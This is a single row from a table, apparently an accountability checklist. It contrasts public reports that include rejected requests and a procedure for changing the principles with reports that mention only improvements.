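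| 10. The public hears the result and can challenge the standard | Reports that include rejected requests, and a procedure for changing the principles | Reports that mention only improvements |
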